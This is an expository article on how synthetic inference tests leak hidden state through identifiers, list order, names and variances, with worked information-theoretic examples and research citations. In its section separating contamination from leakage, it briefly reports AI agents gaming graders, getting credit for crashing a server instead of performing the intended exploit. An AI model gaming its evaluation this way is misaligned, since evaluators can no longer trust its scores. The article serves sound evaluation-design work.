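# Leakage of hidden simulator state in synthetic tests of inference

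## What a test of inference assumes and what counts as a leak

A synthetic task is a test set in a simulated world. A researcher writes a program that builds the world (a factory, a clinic, a game with four buttons), draws its details at random and shows part of it to an agent, usually a language model but sometimes a robot controller or a person. In a test of inference, the researcher hides one detail and asks the agent to work it out from indirect evidence, as a mechanic uses noise and heat to work out which bearing is failing.

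A test of inference assumes that nothing the agent can see bears on the hidden detail except the evidence, which is hard to guarantee. Leakage occurs when something else reveals the detail. For example, the program might list the faulty machine last, give it a higher serial number, or log its messages a second late. An agent that picks up on the pattern gives right answers, and the researcher credits it with a skill it may not have.

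Researchers hide a variable inside a simulation partly because they then know the true answer in every episode without having to ask an expert. More importantly, they also know the probabilities, so they can calculate how well anybody could possibly do. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) describes a task of this kind. In each game, one of four buttons shows red 90% of the time and the other three show red half of the time. The player presses buttons for between 2 and 15 rounds and then names the odd one. Guessing scores 25% and the best possible strategy averages 67.8%. People scored about 61%, which is close to that limit, and the best language models did about as well.

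Because the probabilities were known, Guiomar and colleagues could also split each player's shortfall into the loss from pressing the wrong buttons and the loss from drawing the wrong conclusion from the presses. Results on an ordinary exam question can't be split this way. Longer reasoning cut the loss from wrong conclusions by 10.9 percentage points on average, and the loss from wrong presses by only 3.0.

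Other tests compare whole sets of probabilities. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) introduces ProteinWorld, a configurable environment that imitates scientific discovery, and measures how far a model's stated beliefs are from an exact Bayesian calculation. That calculation requires knowing how probable each observation is given the hidden state. *BayesBench* (2026) lacks an exact reference in two of its four environments, social judgment and medical triage, because the evidence there is ordinary prose, and nobody has an exact formula for the probability of a sentence given, for example, a hidden illness.

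### Partial observability

All of these tasks are partially observable, which means that the world is in a definite state but the agent receives only observations that depend probabilistically on that state. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives the standard formal treatment. Its running example is a robot that moves through an office building and sometimes mistakes a corridor for a corner. The robot cannot observe its location directly, so it keeps a belief state, which is a probability for every place it might be, and updates it after each move and observation.

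In a small example, four cells stand in a row. The third is the goal and looks different from the other three, which look identical. The robot starts in one of those three, with probability one third each. It tries to move east, which works nine times in ten (otherwise it goes west), and does not see the goal. The probabilities are now 0.10 for the first cell and 0.45 each for the second and fourth. After it tries east again and still does not see the goal, they are 0.10, 0.164 and 0.736, so the robot is probably in the fourth cell, even though every cell it has seen looks the same.

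Kaelbling and colleagues point out that a correctly computed belief state is a sufficient statistic, which means that once it is known, the agent's past actions and observations add no information about where the agent is now. This is true because their model lists everything the agent observes. A test designer also has such a list in mind, and a leak occurs when the simulator sends the agent information that isn't on it.

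Z is the hidden variable, the part of the simulator's state that the agent is supposed to infer. E is the intended evidence, the observations the designer intends the agent to use to infer Z. C is a side channel, anything else the agent can observe, such as an identifier, an order, a time, or a turn of phrase. The generator is the program that draws Z and builds the world and its records.

### Eight pumps

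In one example, a simulated plant has eight pumps in eight bays. The generator picks one pump at random and makes it worn. Each pump then gives a single alarm reading, and the alarm sounds with probability 0.8 if the pump is worn and 0.2 if it is healthy. The agent sees the set of eight readings, E, and must name the bay with the worn pump, Z. Pure guessing scores 1/8, or 12.5%.

An ideal observer is a calculation that uses E as well as probability theory allows, so it gives the best result an honest agent can expect. An alarm is four times as likely from a worn pump as from a healthy one, and silence is a quarter as likely. The best rule is therefore to pick a pump whose alarm sounded, at random if there are several, and to pick any pump if all are silent. This rule can succeed in two ways: the worn pump's alarm sounds and the agent picks that pump, or all the pumps are silent and the agent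 guesses correctly.

- The worn pump's alarm sounds (probability 0.8) and the observer picks it from among the pumps that sounded. With k false alarms the chance of picking it is 1/(k + 1), which averages (1 − 0.8⁸)/(8 × 0.2), or 0.520, over the seven healthy pumps.
- The worn pump stays silent (0.2), so do all seven healthy ones (0.8⁷), and a blind guess happens to be right (1/8).

Together:

0.8 × (1 − 0.8⁸)/(8 × 0.2) + 0.2 × 0.8⁷/8 = 0.421

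The ceiling for honest inference is therefore 42.1%. It is this low because the healthy pumps produce 1.4 false alarms per episode on average, so the observer often has to choose between two or three candidates.

Each pump has an identifier from 1 to 8. The test has a leak if the generator gives the worn pump the highest identifier in half of the episodes and assigns identifiers at random in the other half. An agent that ignores the alarms and always names the pump with the highest identifier is then right in all of the first half and one eighth of the second, for an accuracy of 0.5 + 0.5/8 = 56.25%. This is well above the best accuracy possible without the leak, even though the agent uses no readings. An agent that combines the alarms and identifiers optimally reaches 63.2%.

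(It matters how the designer records Z. If Z is the identifier itself and not the bay, there is no separate C to correlate with it, and the same leak shows up as a lopsided draw: pump 8 is worn in 56.25% of episodes.)

A score above 42.1% over enough episodes is thus a warning that something leaks. The number of episodes matters because over 100 episodes the ideal observer's own score has a standard error of about five points. A score below 42.1% doesn't rule out a leak. An agent that names the highest identifier in 60% of episodes and guesses in the rest scores 38.75%, which slightly imperfect inference from alarms could also produce.

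### Measuring a leak in bits

Accuracy depends on how an agent plays. To describe the leak itself, one needs a measure of information, and the usual one goes back to Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. Entropy, written H, is the amount of uncertainty in a variable:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

The entropy H(Z) is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. If one of eight pumps is worn and each is equally likely to be the one, H(Z) is 3 bits, because three yes-or-no questions that each halve the candidates are enough to identify the worn pump. The conditional entropy H(Z | C) is the average uncertainty about Z that remains after seeing C. The mutual information, I(Z; C) = H(Z) − H(Z | C), is zero exactly when seeing C does not change the probabilities of Z.

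With the leaky identifiers, the pump with the highest number has a 9/16 probability of being the worn one, and each of the other seven has a probability of 1/16. The entropy of that distribution is 2.22 bits, down from the original 3 bits, so I(Z; C) is 0.78 bits.

The definition of a leak needs one more step, because what matters is the information that C adds to the evidence. A side channel is a leak when

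I(Z; C | E) = H(Z | E) − H(Z | E, C) > 0

In the pump example, the alarms alone leave 2.01 bits of uncertainty, and the alarms and identifiers together leave 1.48, so the leak adds 0.53 bits of information. This is less than 0.78 because the two sources overlap. The pump with the highest identifier has often also sounded its alarm.

| What the agent uses | Best possible accuracy | Information about Z |
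|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.5% | 0 bits |
| Alarms | 42.1% | 0.99 bits |
| Leaky identifiers | 56.25% | 0.78 bits |
| Alarms and leaky identifiers | 63.2% | 1.52 bits |

In the middle rows, the alarms carry more information than the identifiers but give lower accuracy. The alarms narrow down the likely pumps but often leave a tie, while the identifiers put more than half of the probability on a single pump. A leak of only a little information, measured in bits, can therefore still raise accuracy by many percentage points.

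The definition of a leak conditions on E because C can be related to Z without adding any information beyond E. Suppose the generator adds a line to the plant's log that repeats which alarms sounded. That line is strongly related to Z, but an agent with the readings learns nothing new from it, so I(Z; C | E) is zero and there is no leak.

The leak is harder to detect in the other variant, where every reading is wrong with probability 0.2, whether the pump is worn or healthy. Suppose the generator prints wrong readings with an extra decimal place. The extra decimals are equally likely on every pump, so by themselves they carry no information about which one is worn, and I(Z; C) is zero. But an agent that also has the readings can correct every error and identify the worn pump each time. The leak is 2.01 bits, all the uncertainty that the alarms had left. A blind baseline, a predictor that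 sees only the side channels, would score 12.5% on this simulator and would not detect the leak.

Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, use a quantity of the same form as I(Z; C | E). They study language models that judge whether a public claim is true, and they want the model to rely only on what people could have known at the time of the claim. They write leakage as I(R; K | E), where R is the model's internal representation of the claim, K is how events turned out, and E is the evidence the model receives. They condition on E because good early evidence already points toward the outcome, and a model should not be penalized for following it. Their quantity measures what one model has encoded, whereas I(Z; C | E) measures what the generator exposes to any agent. Whether a given agent uses that information in its answer is a separate question.

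A leak in this sense is also a property of the generator over many episodes, so no single answer can show it. The benchmark *AgentTell* (2026) tests whether web-browsing agents that come across a secret in one task reveal it by a choice in a later one. It makes the same point about its channels, since an agent may pick the option that matches the secret only because it always prefers that option.

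### A horse and a data-mining contest

The classic case is Clever Hans, a horse in Germany that appeared to read, spell, do sums and know the calendar, and answered by tapping a hoof. In *Clever Hans* (1907), the psychologist Oskar Pfungst described how he tested the horse, mainly by asking each question once when the questioner knew the answer and once when nobody present did. Shown a card with a number on it, Hans tapped the right number in 98% of 42 tests when the questioner knew it, and in 8% of 49 tests when nobody did. For addition, two men each whispered one number into the horse's ear, so that only Hans could know the sum. He got 3 of 31 right, compared with 29 of 31 when the men knew both numbers.

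Hans was evidently getting the answer from the people. Pfungst fitted him with large blinders and found that he was right in 89% of tests when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not. The cue was a tiny upward jerk of the head that questioners made unintentionally when the taps reached the right number. Observers who did not know about the movement never noticed it while watching Pfungst work with the horse. In the terms used here, the number on the card is Z, the sight of the card is E, and the jerk is C.

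Anyone who has tried to close a leak will recognize some of the problems in testing the horse Hans. The owner first supplied blinders that were too small, and in 39 of 108 tests nobody could tell whether Hans had peeked. Hans answered correctly in 72% of those tests, and the owner counted them as tests without sight, which made it look as if the horse needed no visual cue. In the calendar test, nobody present was supposed to know the answers. Hans got 4 of 14 dates right, but his keeper was there and happened to know those four. Hans also tended to answer "three" to almost any question, so a correct "three" was little evidence that he knew the answer.

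The general definition comes from data mining, which makes predictions from large sets of records. *Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues, 2012) defines leakage as the introduction of information about the target "that should not be legitimately available to mine from". The paper discusses industry projects and public contests such as the INFORMS 2010 Data Mining Challenge, where leakage had caused controversy. In records from a hospital or a shop, it can be hard to decide which columns a predictor could legitimately have had. This is easier in a synthetic task, at least in principle, because the designer chooses E and whatever belongs to E is legitimate.

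### Contamination, tampering and background knowledge

People often use "leak" for other ways in which a test score can mislead. The remedies differ, so it is worth keeping them apart.

Contamination means that the agent has access to the test's answers. It may have seen them in training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that, for certain tasks in a well-known set of programming problems, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem text. The agent may also look the answers up. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, found that for about 3% of questions on three benchmarks, search-based agents retrieved a copy of the test with its answers from the dataset-sharing site HuggingFace. When the researchers blocked the site,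 accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%.

Freshly drawn episodes separate contamination from a leak. If the generator makes a new plant this morning, no website holds the answer and no model has trained on it, so memorized answers are worthless. The worn pump still has the highest identifier in 56.25% of episodes. (The problems can combine, of course. A model that has read the generator's source code might know the identifier rule in advance.)

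Fact-checking is exposed to both memorized outcomes and evidence that appeared after the claim, and Lu and Setiawan measured the two separately. To test for memorization, they gave a model 2,554 claims with no evidence, first as written and then with the names of people and places masked. Masking reduced the share of true claims that the model recognized as true from 0.42 to 0.13. Overall accuracy fell only from 0.710 to 0.678, because the model got better at rejecting false claims, which were the majority. Later evidence is a side channel in the full sense, since the model receives it with the rest of its materials. It raised accuracy from 0.782 to 0.844 on one dataset, although Lu and Setiawan attribute only about half of that gain to hindsight itself. On a second dataset, where little of the evidence was late, it made almost no difference.

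Gaming the grader also differs from a leak. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman reviewed logs from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models. They distinguish solution contamination from grader gaming, in which an agent exploits a gap in the automatic scoring. In one set of security tasks, agents were supposed to exploit a particular weakness in a server, but in at least 4.8% of logs they got credit for crashing the server instead. That grader was measuring the wrong thing, whereas with a leak the grader marks the answer correctly, because the agent names pump 8 and pump 8 is worn.

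Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *LeakBench* for agents that build medical prediction models. The task is to predict at admission whether a patient will die in hospital, but the records also contain information not known until later, such as the length of the stay. The agents may read all the data, and the evaluator works as designed. Even so, two current models picked the leaking inputs in 10 of 10 runs. When explicitly told to use only what is known at admission, they picked them in 0 of 10. A simple selection procedure with no language model also chose the leaking inputs, so this can happen without any intent to cheat. The pump example is much the same, since an agent that notices the pattern in the identifiers has made a good inference about the generator rather than about pumps.

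Legitimate background knowledge is the hardest case. *Explore or Confirm?* (2026) reports results on the same protein task with real names and with scrambled ones. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 4.78 with scrambled names and 7.59 with real ones, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1.12 and 2.41. A comparison strategy that does not depend on the model scored about the same in both cases, at 4.79 and 4.75. Real names help these models a good deal, presumably because the models can then use what they learned about the protein in training.

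Whether that counts as a leak depends on what the test is for. If the designer wants to know whether a model can learn from measurements alone, the names are a side channel and scrambling them is right. If the question is how useful the model would be to a working protein chemist, the names belong to E, and scrambling them removes help the chemist would have had. No calculation on the simulator can settle this, because I(Z; C | E) is undefined until someone decides what E includes. The ceiling depends on the same decision. The 42.1% ceiling for the pumps is based on all eight being equally likely to be worn. If the plant's records also give each pump's age, older pumps wear out more often, and the designer intends the agent to use this, the ceiling is higher and a score of 50% might be reached without a leak.

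## Identifiers: names and numbers that carry hidden state

In the pump example, the worn pump has the highest identifier in half of the episodes. Ordinary code can produce this pattern without an explicit rule. It does so whenever a counter assigns the identifiers and the order in which the program creates objects depends on Z.

Suppose the generator has two templates for building a plant. The original template builds all eight pumps in random order and makes one of them worn. The other, which a programmer added later, builds seven healthy pumps and then puts a worn one in the empty bay.

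```
worn_bay = random bay from 1 to 8
next_id  = 1

function add_pump(bay, worn):
    create a pump in this bay with id = next_id
    next_id = next_id + 1

if template == "fault added afterwards":     # half of the episodes
    for bay in shuffle(all bays except worn_bay):
        add_pump(bay, worn = false)
    add_pump(worn_bay, worn = true)          # always gets id 8
else:
    for bay in shuffle(all bays):
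        add_pump(bay, worn = (bay == worn_bay))
```

A reviewer who reads only `add_pump` will find nothing wrong with it, because the function never looks at wear when it picks a number. (If the program created the worn pump first, the leak would be the same size, with pump 1 as the giveaway.)

The repair is to number the pumps after building them:

```
build the pumps as before, but without ids
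new_ids = shuffle(1 to 8)
give each pump one number from new_ids
write logs, alarms and file names from the new numbers only
list the pumps in order of the new numbers
```

Each number now belongs to the worn pump in one episode out of eight, and the best possible accuracy falls from 63.2% back to 42.1%. The last two lines are easy to forget, but without them an old number can remain in a log message, and a list in creation order would still put the worn pump last half of the time.

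Hashing the counter, which turns 8 into a random-looking string of letters and digits, leaves the leak in place. A hash that gives every number its own string loses no information, so I(Z; C) stays at 0.78 bits. The hash does hide the order of the numbers from an agent that sees a single episode, but an agent that trains on many episodes, or gets a few solved ones in its prompt, can learn that the pump with one particular string is usually the worn one.

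### Number blocks, file names and seeds

A generator can also give each hidden class its own range of numbers. If the template file for healthy pumps starts numbering at 100 and the one for worn pumps starts at 900, the identifier fully reveals Z.

*Leakage in data mining*, by Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues, describes how the patient identifier predicted cancer remarkably well in KDD Cup 2008, a contest about detecting breast cancer from mammograms. Most competitors ignored the identifier. The likely explanation is that the organizers had merged data from several sources, such as different studies or hospitals, each with its own run of consecutive numbers, and that some sources had chosen patients whose condition they already knew. A patient's number would then identify the source, which would help predict the diagnosis. A synthetic test can have the same problem if a researcher later adds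 500 episodes with an unusual fault and numbers them from 5,001.

File names can leak hidden state when researchers make them descriptive for debugging. An agent that can list the folder containing `plant_017_worn_bay3.json` can read that bay 3 is worn. Seeds, the numbers that start a random-number generator, can also leak it. A programmer who wants reproducible episodes might compute the seed as 1,000 times the worn bay plus the episode number, then print it at the top of the log. An agent that sees seed 3017 could then infer that bay 3 is worn. Even if the seed has no visible pattern, an agent with the generator's code can rerun it with that seed and find the worn bay.

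### What common identifier formats reveal

Simulated offices and help desks often copy the identifiers of real software. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) collects examples from public documentation. The last column below shows how they apply to a simulator.

| Format | Example | Structure | What an agent could learn |
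|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential counter | GitHub issues, Zendesk tickets | 1, 2, 3 and so on | Creation order, and how many items came in between |
| Prefix and counter | ServiceNow records, Jira issues | A type or project code, then a counter | The category as well as the order |
| Message timestamp | Slack | Partly the time in seconds | When the program created the message |
| Snowflake | Discord, X | Time, worker and sequence bits | The time, and which process issued the number |
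| ObjectId | MongoDB | Timestamp, random value, counter | The time and often the order |
| UUIDv7 | PostgreSQL 18, Python 3.14 | 48 bits of time, then mostly random bits | The time to the millisecond |
| UUIDv4 | Customer requests in the experiments | Random apart from a few fixed bits | Nothing, if the draw is independent of Z |

A UUID (universally unique identifier) is a 128-bit number, usually written as 32 hexadecimal digits. Versions 4 and 7 look equally random to a casual reader. One of the version 7 identifiers Ezaki and colleagues used is 01a0dce81a0f75a695dd7757f8ac9e81. Its first twelve digits are the number of milliseconds since the start of 1970, which decodes to 08:49:53 UTC on 26 September 2026.

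If a simulator invents its dates but takes its identifiers from the real clock, the identifiers can reveal the order in which the program wrote its messages. Two messages may be a week apart in the story while their identifiers are two milliseconds apart. Generating all the identifiers within a single millisecond doesn't necessarily hide the order, because Python 3.14 puts a counter after the timestamp. Switching to UUIDv4 removes the order from the identifiers, but not from the list in which the objects appear.

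### Choices that follow an arbitrary number

None of this would affect a score if agents ignored identifiers. In some multi-agent tests, including StarCraft tests, each agent receives its own number as an input. Ezaki and colleagues tested what language models do with such a number.

Each model received a prompt describing it as a member of a group in which each member would either participate or not. The group's goal was to minimize the expected value of (f − q)², where f is the share that participates and q is a target such as 1/3. Members could not communicate. The prompt also contained an irrelevant subject line and an `agent_id`, a random 128-bit number, but no request for a random choice and no suggested use for the identifier.

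All seven model settings with reasoning switched on made choices that depended on the identifier. GPT-6 Sol and two Gemini Flash models tended to participate when the identifier, divided by 2¹²⁸, was below the target, as if the result were a random draw. Ezaki and colleagues found that these models' participation rates were 0.62 to 0.80 higher when this rule predicted participation than when it didn't. GPT-5.4 mini relied more on divisibility, with a difference of 0.32. Three models with reasoning switched off followed neither rule. When given an identical prompt a second time, the threshold-following models repeated their answer in 78% to 92% of cases, compared with about 50% for independent draws.

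Structured identifiers biased the choices in predictable ways. In groups of four with a target of 1/3, sharing one identifier made 91% of GPT-6 Sol's groups unanimous, compared with the 19% expected from independent choices. With separate UUIDv7s from the same millisecond, Sol participated 95% of the time, because the current date puts their values at about 1/157 of the full range, below the 1/3 target. The experimenters then varied the date inside the identifier (2016, 2026 or 2036) and used much smaller targets. Sol participated in 95% of answers where the identifier's value was below the target and in 0.5% where it was above.

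Small counters, such as pump numbers, gave the strangest results. Agents 1 to 4 participated in 92%, 2%, 100% and 34% of Sol's groups, which is quite different from what Ezaki and colleagues had predicted. In one run with no identifier, Sol's participation rate differed by 0.43 depending on whether a Japanese subject line had certain properties, such as a length divisible by 3. The effect was about zero with English subject lines.

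This does not prove that models look for leaks. The identifiers carried no information about a right answer, and the task more or less called for a random choice, with nothing else in the prompt to base one on. Renaming the field to `record_id` also reduced the effect from 0.84 to 0.38 for Sol and from 0.94 to 0.25 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and a pump's number is more like a record's ID than an agent's own. But telling Sol to choose at random and independently only reduced the effect from 0.92 to 0.67, so an instruction to ignore identifiers is not much of a safeguard.

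Such habits can affect scores on the pump test because the alarms often leave a tie. Two agents could read the alarms perfectly and differ only in how they break ties, with one picking the highest-numbered pump and the other the lowest. With clean identifiers, both score 42.1%. With leaky identifiers, the first agent picks the worn pump in 84.2% of the episodes where that pump is number 8. It scores 63.2% overall, the highest score possible, without noticing the leak. The second agent scores 29.5%. A researcher comparing these scores would wrongly conclude that the first agent is much more skilled.

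### Renumbering the nodes of a graph

The direct way to check whether results depend on identifiers is to change only the identifiers. Herbst, Karbeska and colleagues (2025) did this in *Lost in Serialization* for graphs, which are networks of nodes joined by edges. A language model gets a graph as text, for example "nodes from 1 to 19" and a list of connected pairs, and answers a question such as which route between two nodes is shortest. The numbering is arbitrary, so it shouldn't affect how hard the question is.

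Herbst and colleagues used a benchmark called Erdős, which has 49 tasks with 100 test graphs each. They compared general Qwen models with G1, a version of Qwen that other researchers had trained on graph problems from the same benchmark. This training had raised the larger model's accuracy from 34.0% to 69.1%. They then renumbered every graph at random ten times, sorting the edges again each time so that edge order wouldn't introduce a second difference.

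Renumbering the nodes lowered accuracy on some tasks, and G1 generally lost more than Qwen. The task of pairing off as many nodes as possible in a bipartite graph shows why. The nodes in such a graph form two groups, such as workers and jobs, and every edge runs from one group to the other. In the Erdős graphs, the first group is always numbered 1 to x and the second group has the remaining numbers, so a model that has learned this pattern doesn't need to work out the groups from the edges. Renumbering mixes the numbers across the two groups, which removes this shortcut.

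This case doesn't quite fit the definition of a leak as I(Z; C | E) > 0. The edges already determine the best pairings, so the numbering adds zero bits for an ideal observer with unlimited time. But it reduces the work needed to find the pairings, which is just as bad for a test of reasoning because the researcher wanted to measure that work. An audit that measured only bits would miss the problem.

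Overall, on tasks with a numerical answer, G1's answers varied less across renumberings than Qwen's. Herbst and colleagues attribute this mostly to G1 being right more often, since a model that gets the answer right under every numbering is automatically consistent. So a model can be more consistent on average and still use a shortcut on one of the tasks.

They also shuffled the edges but kept the numbers the same. On the pairing task, the smaller G1 model's score fell from 73.0% with sorted edges to 15.2% with shuffled ones, while the much larger gpt-oss-120B's score fell from 94.0% to 69.7%. On another task, finding a set of nodes adjacent to all the others, the G1 model scored about 99% either way.

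Shuffling the list changes two things, so the fall to 15.2% is not clear evidence of another leak. The model has to search the whole list for a node's neighbors, which mostly stand together when the list is sorted. Shuffling also randomly swaps the two ends of an edge, which removes a cue, since the first node of each pair in the sorted version always came from the first group. The scores don't show how much each change contributed. Renumbering and then sorting is a better test for identifiers because it leaves the amount of work about the same.

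### Why graph neural networks overfit to identifiers

Graph neural networks process a graph directly instead of reading it as text. They repeatedly update each node's description using information from its neighbors. Nodes whose surroundings look alike end up with identical descriptions, so a basic network can't determine whether a node belongs to a triangle.

Unique identifiers solve this in principle. The nodes pass their identifiers along the edges for two steps, and the network then checks whether two of them match. The values don't matter beyond whether they match. But ordinary training doesn't force a network to learn this method. If each node carries 64 random numbers and the training set is limited, some of those numbers will correlate with the right answers by chance, and learning those correlations reduces the training error. The standard precaution is to draw new numbers throughout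 training.

Bechler-Speicher, Eliasof and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Invariance to Node Identifiers in Graph Neural Networks*, found that this precaution is not enough. They gave a graph new random identifiers 10,000 times and measured how often the network gave its most common answer, a share they call the invariance ratio. A ratio of 1 means that the identifiers never change the answer, and the minimum for a yes-or-no question is 0.5. The ratio usually started high and fell during training. For a type of network called TransformerConv, the final ratio on the training data was 0.79 for predicting whether a molecule inhibits HIV and 0.50 for predicting whether a molecule crosses the blood-brain barrier. In the second task, the answer therefore depended almost entirely on which random numbers the atoms had received.

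The remedy, ICON, runs each training graph with two sets of identifiers and penalizes the network for any difference between the two final descriptions. The penalty applies only to the last layer, because a network whose every layer ignores the identifiers' values can provably do no more than a network without identifiers.

On the triangle task, a network called GraphConv scored as follows:

| Identifiers | Similar graphs | Denser graphs |
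|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 53.7% |
| Random | 74.9% | 57.0% |
| Random, with ICON | 88.5% | 78.2% |

These identifiers were random and carried no hidden state, so relying on them mostly hurt performance. If a simulator's identifiers do leak hidden state, a network that learns to rely on them will score higher when the test episodes come from the same generator as the training episodes.

The invariance ratio also works for the pump test. One can renumber the pumps in one episode many times and check whether the agent still names the same bay. A ratio below 1 doesn't prove that the agent is using hidden state leaked through the numbers, because an agent that relies on the alarms and breaks ties by pump number will also change its answer.

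### Variable names and causal discovery

Programmers name each object after what it is, so a generator's code is full of names like `worn_pump`, `decoy_valve` and `true_cause`. These names reach the agent when the program prints its internal objects, or when an error message includes one, as in "cannot restart worn_pump". Giving every object a separate display name fixes this, provided error messages use it too.

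Names are harder to deal with in causal discovery, where the task is to work out from a table of measurements which variable influences which. Given columns called "altitude" and "temperature", a language model can tell that altitude influences temperature without reading the measurements. In a test of inference from data, the direction of influence is Z, the measurements are E and the column names are C. Such names can help a model a good deal, as they did on the protein task in *Explore or Confirm?*.

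The usual remedy is to rename the columns V1, V2 and so on, but this can leave other clues in place. The table may list causes before effects. A pair of columns that range from −20 to 35 and from 0 to 4,000 still looks like temperature and altitude. A famous dataset may be recognizable from its number of columns and a few typical values.

If a researcher asks a language model after the test whether it can identify what the disguised names refer to, the answer is weak evidence either way. If the model says yes and offers a guess, it may have made up a plausible story because it was asked for one, or, if it has also seen the measurements, it may have based the guess on those instead of the names. If it says no, the names may still have influenced its answers, because a model's account of its reasoning may not match how it reached them. For this reason, Ezaki and colleagues did not treat the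 summaries they collected of their models' reasoning as faithful accounts.

Leaks are also hard to detect statistically, even for a human expert, because a leak is a pattern over many episodes and the reviewer usually sees only one. A bipartite graph with its first group numbered 1 to 9 looks normal. In the pump test, a single episode in which pump 8 is worn is only 4.5 times as likely under the leaky generator as under a clean one, and any other result favors the clean generator by two to one. An episode from the leaky generator provides 0.78 bits of evidence on average, so even a reviewer who already suspects the highest number needs about 13 episodes to reach odds of 1,000 to 1.

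A more informative check is to swap the names "altitude" and "temperature", leave the measurements where they are, and rerun the test over many tables. If the model's arrows keep following the names, its answers depend on the names.

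## Ordering: lists, mentions and the order of causes

A generator that gives every object a neutral name still has to print the objects in some order. If that order depends on the hidden variable, it is a side channel. Reviewers easily miss it because every list has an order, and most orders carry no information.

Suppose the pump test replaces its table of eight readings with an alarm log that names only the bays where an alarm sounded. The program simulates the worn pump first and then appends the false alarms as distractors:

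```
log = []
if random() < 0.8: log.append(worn_bay)
for bay in shuffle(all bays except worn_bay):
    if random() < 0.2: log.append(bay)
```

This log contains the same information as the table, apart from the order of its lines. But an agent that always names the first bay in the log is right whenever the worn pump's alarm sounded, which happens in 80% of episodes. Guessing when the log is empty raises its accuracy to 80.5%. An agent that ignores the order of the lines can still reach at most 42.1%.

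Shuffling the finished log removes the leak, and so does sorting it by bay number. An order computed only from things the agent can see adds no information. Sorting by a field the agent can't see can leak that field's values. For example, a programmer might sort the table of pumps by condition while debugging and later delete that column. The rows keep their order, so the worn pump is last in every episode, because "worn" comes after "healthy" in the alphabet.

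Multiple-choice tests have the same problem if the program writes the right answer first and the wrong ones after it. Most designers know to shuffle the options, but that doesn't help if the values of the wrong options reveal the right one. Suppose the right answer is 50 and the program creates the wrong options by subtracting 10, adding 10 and adding 20. With this method, the right answer is always the second smallest, wherever it appears in the list.

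### Which event a sentence mentions first

Order also matters within a sentence. In *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024) invented 100 events (event1, event2 and so on) and drew a hidden graph of which event causes which. For their main test of word order, they fine-tuned Llama 2 on 36,000 scenarios that stated only which events came before which. They then gave the model pairs in which one event causes the other and had it choose between three options: the first causes the second, the second causes the first, or neither. Guessing would score 33.3%.

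In one version of the training text, the earlier event always came first in the sentence, as in "event4 preceded event9". The model then answered correctly 92.59% of the time when the test wording was "event4 causes event9", but only 1.85% of the time when it was "event9 is caused by event4". It had learned to keep the two names in the familiar order, even where that reversed the meaning. After training on text with the names the other way round ("event9 followed event4"), the two scores were 0% and 100%. Models with 13 and 70 billion parameters did no better than this 7-billion-parameter model. Testing only the wording that matched the training order would have made the model look very good at causal inference.

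Rewording even 10% of the statements so that the later event came first made the models rely much less on position. With the order fully random, Joshi and colleagues found that the models also took "X happened before Y" to mean that X caused Y, and the larger models did this more often. In every tested pair, X did cause Y in the hidden graph, so a benchmark that only compared answers with the graph would have marked these answers as correct, even though the text stated only which event came first.

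*LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) describes a later test of word order on several models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5. Some did much worse when a text put the effect before the cause, especially if the text only implied the causal link. None of these models is current, and the Llama result concerns what a model learns from training text rather than from a prompt. Neither work shows how strongly a current agent would follow the order of mention in a case file. The precaution is still easy to take, since a generator can hold a template for each order and pick one at random.

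### A chain of three variables

Researchers have measured ordering leaks most thoroughly in causal discovery from tables of numbers. Even when the column names are meaningless and the columns are shuffled, it may still be possible to infer the order of causes from the numbers.

Since the true causes in real data are rarely known, most tests of causal discovery use simulated data. The generator draws a random graph of arrows with no loops and gives each arrow a weight. Each variable is then the weighted sum of its direct causes plus some random noise of its own. The simplest interesting case is a chain, X1 → X2 → X3, with every weight equal to 1 and every noise term N having variance 1:

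X1 = N1  
X2 = X1 + N2  
X3 = X2 + N3

The noise terms are independent, so their variances add up along the chain, and the three variables have variances of 1, 2 and 3. Sorting the columns by variance gives the causal order.

Whether this is a leak depends, as always, on what the designer counts as evidence. Much of the theory of causal discovery works from the pattern of independence between variables. In this chain, X1 and X3 are correlated, but X1 tells you nothing more about X3 once you know X2. The same is true if the arrows run from X3 back to X1, or if X2 causes both of the others. These three graphs form a Markov equivalence class, a set of graphs that imply the same independences. If E is the pattern of independence and the three graphs are equally likely, E leaves log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, of uncertainty. The variances remove all of it:

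| True graph | Variances of X1, X2, X3 | Correlation of X1 and X2 | Correlation of X2 and X3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 → X2 → X3 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| X1 ← X2 ← X3 | 3, 2, 1 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| X1 ← X2 → X3 | 2, 1, 2 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Standardizing the data, the obvious repair, shifts and rescales each column to mean 0 and variance 1. This leaves correlations unchanged, so the last two columns of the table still distinguish the three graphs. X3 is more strongly correlated with X2 than X2 is with X1, because X2 varies more than X1 while the noise stays the same size. If a solver knows that the weights and noise variances are all 1, standardizing removes none of the 1.58 bits. With random weights, this pattern in the correlations is only a tendency, though often a strong one.

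### Varsortability and the sorting baseline

Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald introduced a measure of this pattern, called varsortability, in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (2021). (A DAG is a directed acyclic graph, one whose arrows never form a loop.) Varsortability is the share of directed paths that start at a variable with a lower variance than the one they end at, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means sorting by variance gives a correct causal order, 0 means it gives the order exactly backward, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance. The chain's varsortability is 1 because variance rises along all three of its paths (X1 to X2, X2 to X3, and X1 to X3).

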